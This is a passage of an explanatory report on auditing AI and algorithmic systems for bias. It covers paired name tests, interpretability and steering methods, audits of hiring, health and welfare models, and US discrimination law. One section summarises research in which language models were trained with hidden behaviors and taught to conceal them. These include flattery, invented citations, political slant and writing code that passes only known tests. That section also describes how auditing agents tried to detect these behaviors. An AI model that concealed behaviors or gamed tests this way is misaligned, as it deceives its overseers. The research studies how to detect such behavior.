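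Two of the four prompts did not mention names. In one, the model was told to favor applicants whose careers and neighborhoods matched those of the lender's most stable past customers, and it approved 15.6% of applicants with White names and 7.8% of those with Black names. In the other, it was told to apply extra scrutiny to "atypical" profiles, and the gap was 1.8 points, or nine applicants. A lender could plausibly write either instruction without intending to discriminate. A paired test using the lender's own prompt could then detect the gap without access to the model's activations.

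## What do internal methods miss or get wrong?

Internal methods often miss biases that the auditor hasn't thought to test for, and some raise false alarms. Steering a model to reduce one bias can make another worse, or can lower a bias score partly because the model answers fewer questions. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers knew the right answer because they had planted a behavior in the model or could check an explanation by experiment.

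### Shortcuts planted in image models

Two studies from 2022 set out the problem using image classifiers rather than language models, and are now mainly of historical interest. The first, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), trained classifiers to rely on a shortcut and tested whether someone unaware of the shortcut could discover it. One classifier judged a young person's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images from children before puberty, so the model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

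To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images it had placed in other classes and counted how many it then classified as "before puberty". They treated a model as faulty if more than 85% switched to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and shortcut.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output. For concept activation, they used TCAV, the method described earlier. Training-example ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

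The heat maps did highlight the tag in models that relied on it, but they also highlighted it in models that ignored it. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match and two random images score close to 0. These are the results for a classifier of dog breeds:

| Heat-map method | Match with the tag, faulty model | Match with the tag, normal model |
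|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the simplest method, the match was slightly better when the model ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers gave it examples of the tag or the stripes, it detected the models that relied on them, but it had trouble detecting reliance on the blurred background even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores were much the same for faulty and normal models, so an auditor who hadn't thought of the tag would have had no reason to suspect it. Training-example ranking had a similar limitation, because the auditor had to choose an image that contained the shortcut.

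The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who didn't know about the possible shortcuts gave faulty models a median rating of 4 when they saw only the predictions. The median fell to 3 when they also saw any of the three kinds of explanation, which was still not low enough to reject a faulty model. Among participants the researchers had warned about the shortcuts, only those using TCAV rejected faulty models, with a median rating of 2.

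Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human user with a trained classifier. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 200 models to sort pictures of simple shapes, 100 of which relied on the shortcut. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which of the remaining 60 relied on the shortcut, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

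| Type of explanation | Accuracy on the dSprites images | Accuracy on the 3dshapes images |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training examples | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

On the 3dshapes dataset, heat maps could be used to identify the faulty models even when the image didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. A person looking at those heat maps would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

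This shows that the information exists, but the researchers trained the classifier on 140 models that they had already labeled as relying on that shortcut or not. Auditors usually lack such a collection. An auditor with one finished hiring model could build one only by deciding in advance which bias to plant.

### Hidden behaviors in language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set up a similar test with language models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained the models not to admit to them. The behaviors, which are mostly not demographic biases, include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The closest to a group bias is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating other users normally.

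An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which all generated varied prompts automatically, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

The researchers also tested five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Whether the tools helped depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. For models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the tools changed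 the rate by only about one point. With stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

One model was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two of the prompt-generating tools. For the model that favored Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, but the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a prompt-generating tool.

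Useful clues didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering a model toward honesty was worse than using no tool, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to misconduct they hadn't committed. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

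How researchers plant a behavior can matter as much as which tool they use to look for it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but internal tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on the quirk, but only 16.3% for models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. The oracles also did poorly when the researchers blended the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a model learns a stereotype.

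The tools generally worked best when researchers could compare the altered model with the original. Someone auditing a hiring model for stereotypes has no unbiased original to compare it with. Success rates on planted behaviors may therefore overstate how well these tools find a bias that a model learned from ordinary text, although neither study tested this directly.

### Can activations predict what a change would do?

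Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviors that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected answers to real prompts, then edits the prompts to find out what causes them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

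The August 2026 study used such experiments to test three tools that read activations. One language model, the predictor, received a conversation with Gemma and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change a particular behavior. The predictor could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The researchers had run all 1,294 proposed edits, so they knew the outcome of each. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5.

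| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini a much worse predictor. Giving Opus more tool calls or more activations to read didn't help either.

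The tools' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never the causal link between them. The researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that did change the behavior, and found the cause stated explicitly for only three. The outputs could therefore show that the model encoded a piece of information without showing whether that information affected its behavior.

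The natural-language autoencoder's outputs made Opus, the predictor, more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% for edits that did. A bias auditor who made the same mistake would miss more of the features that a model uses.

In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. With these descriptions, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference, although it had leaned toward the right answer when given only the conversation.

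The study excluded steering, activation patching and all other interventions, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could run something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The findings therefore apply to reading activations, not to the steering audits described earlier. The study also tested a broad mix of odd behaviors rather than demographic biases. An auditor who can edit the prompt has little need for a prediction, since a paired test measures the effect directly. Karvonen and colleagues see their result mainly as a warning about harder questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized a test without saying so.

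### Side effects of steering against bias

Interventions also have problems. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an attempt to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet by strengthening or weakening 29 features found with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, the question benchmark described earlier. They kept steering strengths between −5 and 5, a range that did little damage to the model's general knowledge.

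Moving a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, though an auditor might expect from the label that strengthening it would make the model more careful. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. The automatically generated label describes the topics the feature responds to, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's answers.

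In a similarly surprising result, strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while strengthening a feature about immigration itself raised it by 3.9 points.

Other features had the effect their labels suggested. Strengthening "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias in all nine of BBQ's categories. Strengthening the latter feature reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. These 29 features are a tiny sample of the millions in the model. The bias tests were also multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how steering would affect real decisions. In a limited comparison on political questions, changing the prompt had about as many side effects as steering.

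In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing one bias in a model affects others. Each of their 160 experiments on ten models targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession with one of four methods: two removed a concept direction from the activations, one edited the weights, and one added instructions to the prompt. Only 20.6% of the experiments significantly improved the score for the targeted bias, while 31.5% of the scores for other biases got significantly worse. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent these concepts in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others.

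But a worse score in this study doesn't always mean more bias, because it combines bias with coherence:

score = coherence × min(*s*, 100 − *s*) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, and *s* is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. If coherence is 95 and *s* is 60, the score is 76. If steering lowers coherence to 85 and leaves *s* at 60, the score falls to 68 even though the model is no more biased. Results for religion are also noisy because they are based on only 78 examples.

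For stereotypes alone, removing the direction at one layer reduced the targeted bias in 35% of runs, and removing it at five layers reduced it in 42.5%. A change with no consistent effect would reduce it about half the time. Editing the weights reduced it in 72.5% of runs, but its effects varied the most from one model to another.

### When a lower bias score means fewer answers

A steered model can also get a better bias score by avoiding the question. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with BBQ's ambiguous questions. The score for these is the share of questions that the model answers with something other than "not known", multiplied by its preference for stereotypes in those answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

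Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, and 60 of its answers follow the stereotype. Its preference is 0.5 and its score is 0.40. If steering cuts the number of answers to 40, 30 of which follow the stereotype, the score falls to 0.20 but the preference stays at 0.5. The steered model does better on these questions because it guesses less, but when it does answer, it is just as likely as before to choose the stereotype.

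Li and colleagues removed a bias direction from five models. The table shows three of the 11 categories for Qwen2.5-7B. The preference is the score divided by the share answered.

| Category | Ambiguous questions answered | Ambiguous score | Preference in those answers | Score when the text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and economic status | 89.2% → 54.2% | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
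| Age | 97.9% → 65.2% | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Religion | 84.5% → 48.5% | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

For social and economic status, steering reduced both parts of the score. For religion, the overall score hardly changed, but only because a sharp drop in answers offset a stronger preference for stereotypes. Bias also increased on the religion questions whose text gives the answer.

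Across 99 combinations of model and settings, a drop in the number of answers explained more than half of the change in the score in 17% of cases, and all of it in 11%. Such a drop isn't the usual explanation for an improvement, but it is common enough to check for. Steering also wrongly changed 20.8% of responses to "not known" in a sample of 1,500 questions whose text supplied the answer.

The effect depends on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B, steering hardly changed how often the model answered ambiguous questions, and on questions whose text gives the answer, it lowered the bias score in all six categories. An auditor who steers a model should therefore report how often it answers as well as how biased its answers are. The neutrality feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may also have worked partly by making the model answer less often, but Anthropic's bias scores don't distinguish fewer answers from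 less biased ones.

Steering can improve an internal measure without improving the output. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing a gender direction from the five most gender-sensitive layers of two Qwen models cut a measure of internal bias by a factor of three to eight but did not reduce bias in the models' recommendations. The paper treats the internal change as a success in its own right, though it would not help a user who still gets biased recommendations.

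### Combinations and proxies

Many of these methods look for a concept along a single direction, and some biases don't have one. Suppose a hiring model's internal estimate of reliability is one point too high for White men and Black women, and one point too low for Black men and White women. If the four groups are the same size, the average error is zero for Black applicants, White applicants, men and women. The usual steering vectors for race and gender come from differences between such averages, so they would not capture this bias, and removing both would leave it in place. To find it, an auditor would have to suspect that the combination of race and gender matters and compare all four groups.

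Proxies cause a related problem, because a model can respond to race through features that an auditor's race vector doesn't include. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) is more encouraging than most of the research on this point. Its race vectors, each learned from one dataset, significantly reduced the effect of race on predictions in seven of eight tests, including tests on a second dataset. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace, by contrast, carried over poorly from one prompt to another.

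The exception involved COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. The researchers suspect that the vector failed because they varied race but left unchanged other features that were closely correlated with it. In general, vectors learned from examples with only the race changed had the largest effect, but they also reduced accuracy the most. When a language model rewrote the examples instead, the vectors had a smaller effect and reduced accuracy little or not at all. The choice of examples thus affects what a vector captures, which may also partly explain why Cyberey and colleagues' two race vectors gave such different results for the same legal model.

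Cardozo and colleagues cite earlier research on training models so that several explanation methods all fail to reveal their unfairness. A developer who knew which methods an auditor planned to use might therefore be able to make the explanations look fair.

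## What have audits of deployed systems been able to show?

Audits of deployed systems have found racial gaps in job recommendations, a health algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients, and a welfare fraud model that gave higher risk scores to women and to people who spoke little Dutch. The auditors were limited by what they could access, and records of real people and outcomes were often more useful to them than the model itself.

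### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendations that the hiring vendor pymetrics had made to real employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's current staff in that role from other players. The model marks each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". Positions received 2,404 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to consider anyone the model didn't recommend.

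Pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The records included scores, recommendations and, for about 40% of applicants, self-reported race. Under the agreement, the company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not block its publication.

With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results and also found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

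US guidelines, however, apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if that group's selection rate was less than 80% of the highest group's and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
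|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%.

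These counts are corrected because, with so many positions tested, some would fail by chance. Without the correction, 136 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 75 on Asian applicants. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to an agency investigating a single employer.

### How gaps disappear in the total

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, with these invented results:

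| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but in opposite directions, so the total looks perfectly equal. To check whether the finance gap could be due to chance, the auditor divides the difference in rates by its standard error. If *p̂* is the selection rate for both groups combined, then

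*z* = (0.60 − 0.40) / √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.20 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02) = 2.83

This is above the usual cutoff of 1.96. A Black applicant for the finance job would still have seen no sign of a problem in the total.

Combining jobs can also shrink a gap without any reversal. Suppose the finance job is one of five, and the system recommends 60 of 100 applicants from each group for each of the other four. The total is then 56% for Black applicants and 60% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.93. This dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancelling does. Black applicants still had a lower rate than White applicants in the pymetrics total, and only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so large reversals were rare.

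Combining results across even some positions can hide disparities in individual ones. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by type of occupation, the ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to tell vendors to merge data from several employers in a similar way.

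Dividing applicants by both race and gender produced higher figures. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because the highest rate tends to be higher among many small groups than among a few large ones.

### What the hiring records could and could not show

The models scored applicants only on how they played the games, so a paired test that changed applicants' names would have found no difference in scores. An auditor with access to the models would also have needed the applicants' records to calculate selection rates for each job.

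The records also let the researchers follow people from one employer to another. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so different models score the same data. An audit of one employer could not have detected this pattern, although it is not evidence of bias against a group.

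To find out whether these people could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers needed the vendor's cooperation because they did not have the models.

The study shows disparities in outcomes but not their causes. The researchers did not know how well applicants would have done the job, how employers used the recommendations, or whether a different model would have met an employer's needs with a smaller gap. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, co-author Sarah Bana suggests that employers advance a small random sample of the candidates their software would reject and track their performance, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

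### An earlier audit of the same vendor

The vendor, pymetrics, had already passed an audit that gave outsiders much deeper access. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined the code the company used to train its models, including code from seven completed projects for employers. They also had the training and test data for one of these projects. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, but the auditors controlled what they published.

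The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. They also tried to produce a biased model by manipulating the data an employer supplies, but every attempt either failed the fairness check or ended in a model that passed it. A data scientist could have skipped the check, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second person.

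The audit covered only the tests that pymetrics ran before releasing a model. These tests typically used more than 10,000 people from the company's database, with equal numbers from each racial group. The people who later applied for a particular job could differ considerably from that group, and a model that produces even results for one population may not do so for another. The auditors had agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender, and they did not audit the company's checks on models already in use.

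The two studies are therefore compatible. Wilson and colleagues showed that a safeguard worked as described, while Bommasani and colleagues showed that real applicants could still face large gaps. Neither study tested why the safeguard failed to prevent those gaps. Possible reasons include differences between the test group and actual applicants, and changes that pymetrics made for particular employers.

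### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm excluded race from its inputs. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They also had its inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' later costs and medical records.

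Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, for instance, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs averaged $1,801 less per year for Black patients than for White patients. The researchers cite barriers to getting care and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore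 underestimate how sick Black patients are.

The researchers estimated the effect with a simulated ranking. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Swapping names or probing for race would not have exposed the problem with using cost as the target. If a Black patient and a White patient each have four chronic conditions, but their care next year will cost $7,000 and $8,800 respectively, a perfect predictor of cost gives the White patient the higher score. Changing the patients' names or recorded races doesn't alter either score, because the algorithm doesn't use that information.

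Probing for race would not reveal which target the developer had chosen. A probe might recover race from the algorithm's data, since Black patients had more emergency care and fewer specialist visits, but it could do the same with an algorithm that correctly predicted health from the same insurance records. The fault could be present even if the probe failed to recover race. In the toy hiring model, the weight on *g* could be 0, and the problem would be that *q* measured the wrong thing.

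Even comparing error rates would have missed the problem if the auditor had treated costs as the correct answer. Someone who knew that the algorithm predicted costs could have suspected a fault, but measuring its effect required separate data on patients' health. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now includes a question for auditors about whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

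The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data to see how much the target mattered:

| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs that this 3% accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

They then worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the target to a mix of health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

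Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, reports that Optum made the algorithm and called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also consider other information. Doctors at the hospital in the study did make the final decision for many patients, but this corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

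### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Journalists obtained even more of the system in Rotterdam, which used a model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom that worked with WIRED, made more than 100 public records requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city that handed over its trained model.

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues (2023) report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city gave them the source code, a list of the model's 315 inputs, evaluations of its performance and eventually the model file. The city refused to supply the training data, then accidentally included them, without names, in the code behind a set of charts. The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions. Each year, the city investigated the roughly 1,000 recipients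 with the highest scores.

The journalists first compared scores across real groups in the training data, counting the top 10% as high risk. They then ran a version of the paired test. For gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both.

Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. But when the journalists set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the share of people at high risk was only 1.09 times the normal level. Most of the disparity therefore came from other characteristics that parents shared.

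The simple comparison understated the effect of gender because other characteristics partly offset it. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only gender changed. In this test, women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

Language had a larger effect. Setting all the language inputs to poor Dutch instead of good Dutch made people 2.2 times as likely to receive a high-risk score. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights regards selecting people for investigation based on their language as indirect discrimination by origin. Combinations of characteristics had the strongest effects. When the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

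An auditor who could submit unlimited invented cases could have run most of these tests without the model file, but would still have needed the list of inputs and realistic records to change. The other documents revealed things that no query could, including that the source code contained a test for bias against certain groups, which the city confirmed it had never used. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, reports that a city official had nevertheless told a broadcaster there was "no bias in both the input and output".

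The model's scores for young people were especially unreliable because age was its most important input, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have contained about 880.

The journalists did not have the labels showing who had committed fraud, so they could not compare error rates. Women might have received higher scores because they committed more fraud, because past investigators had looked harder at them, or because the model was wrong. The tests also included some unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child. Altered activations raise a similar problem, since a model's output for an unrealistic case may be weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

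Rotterdam acknowledged the findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. None of its 15 inputs directly stated gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score.

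Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had human experts check the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports used the results to compare several definitions of fairness:

| Measure | Applicants without Dutch citizenship | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
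| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harsher on people without Dutch citizenship by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch people by the last, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing to justify an investigation. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

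The city then retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. In the tests before the pilot, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other people.

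From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on all new applications. The nationality gap reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but the number of investigations rose and the success rate hardly changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

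The training data may be part of the explanation. More than half of the cases in it deserved investigation, while the city's staff normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. This could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias reversed. The city had full access to a model designed to be easy to understand, yet it discovered the reversal only by using the model on new applicants. Similarly, the X-ray models described earlier could be fair at one hospital but were not reliably fair at another.

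Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests and the city ran them. The city returned counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic characteristics. From these, the journalists could calculate the error rates they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Because the counts for gender and citizenship were separate, the journalists also could not tell how the model treated women without Dutch citizenship. The error rates are less certain because they depend on staff's judgments about who deserved investigation, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

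### Probes and concept attribution

None of these audits used probes or concept attribution on a neural network. Three of the systems had no layers of activations to probe. The hiring models in the 2021 audit were support vector machines, an older method, with 64 inputs, and the two Dutch cities used models based on decision trees. For the health algorithm, the researchers relied on its inputs, scores and target.

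The probing and steering experiments in earlier sections examined neural networks, but they used research models, benchmark questions or simulated decisions. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet came closest to an audit of a deployed system because the model was a commercial product, but the experiment tested only answers to multiple-choice questions.

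## What evidence could a regulator rely on?

For a disparate-impact claim, the most useful evidence is a record of who applied, whom the system selected, and whether its scores predict good work. For a disparate-treatment claim, the evidence that fits most closely is a paired test, which shows whether a protected trait changed the decision. Evidence from a model's internals could help explain a gap between groups, but none of the main US or EU rules on automated hiring sets a passing threshold for such evidence.

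### What each claim has to prove

Disparate impact entered US employment law in 1971 with the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the jobs. The Court held that such requirements could be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

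Congress added the theory to the text of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises federal agencies on the law, describes three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
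2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The first step requires selection rates for the specific practice being challenged. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that relied only on the racial makeup of an Alaska salmon cannery's workforce. For hiring software, this means separating the software's decisions from those that recruiters make later. Suppose a model passes 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and recruiters then hire 10% of the White applicants who passed and 13.3% of the Black ones. The employer hires 6% of each group, but Black applicants pass the screen at 0.75 times the White rate. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an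 even final result does not excuse a discriminatory earlier step.

Paired tests and probes don't help with the second step, because they don't show whether a high score predicts good work. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it could not link to the job. Many of the women had already worked successfully as drivers. The company settled in 2021 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Burrows chaired at the time.

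The third step requires someone to build or find an alternative, such as the version of the health algorithm that predicted illness instead of cost. Whether that version would count as "equally effective" depends on whether the algorithm is meant to find patients who are sick or patients whose care is expensive.

Title VII's ban on disparate treatment applies when an employer acts against someone "because of" a protected trait. The Office of Legal Counsel reads this as requiring that the trait made a difference to the decision, which is almost exactly what a paired test measures. A paired test can also find discrimination that selection rates don't show, as in the toy hiring model that penalized one group but still selected 80% of both.

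The law protects majority and minority groups alike, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). The audits in which chat models favored Black or female applicants could therefore be evidence of discrimination against White or male applicants.

Intent is harder to prove. A paired test can show that a name changed a model's decision, but not that the employer wanted this or knew about it. An employer that saw the result and kept using the model would have a weaker defense.

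### Can an inferred race or gender count?

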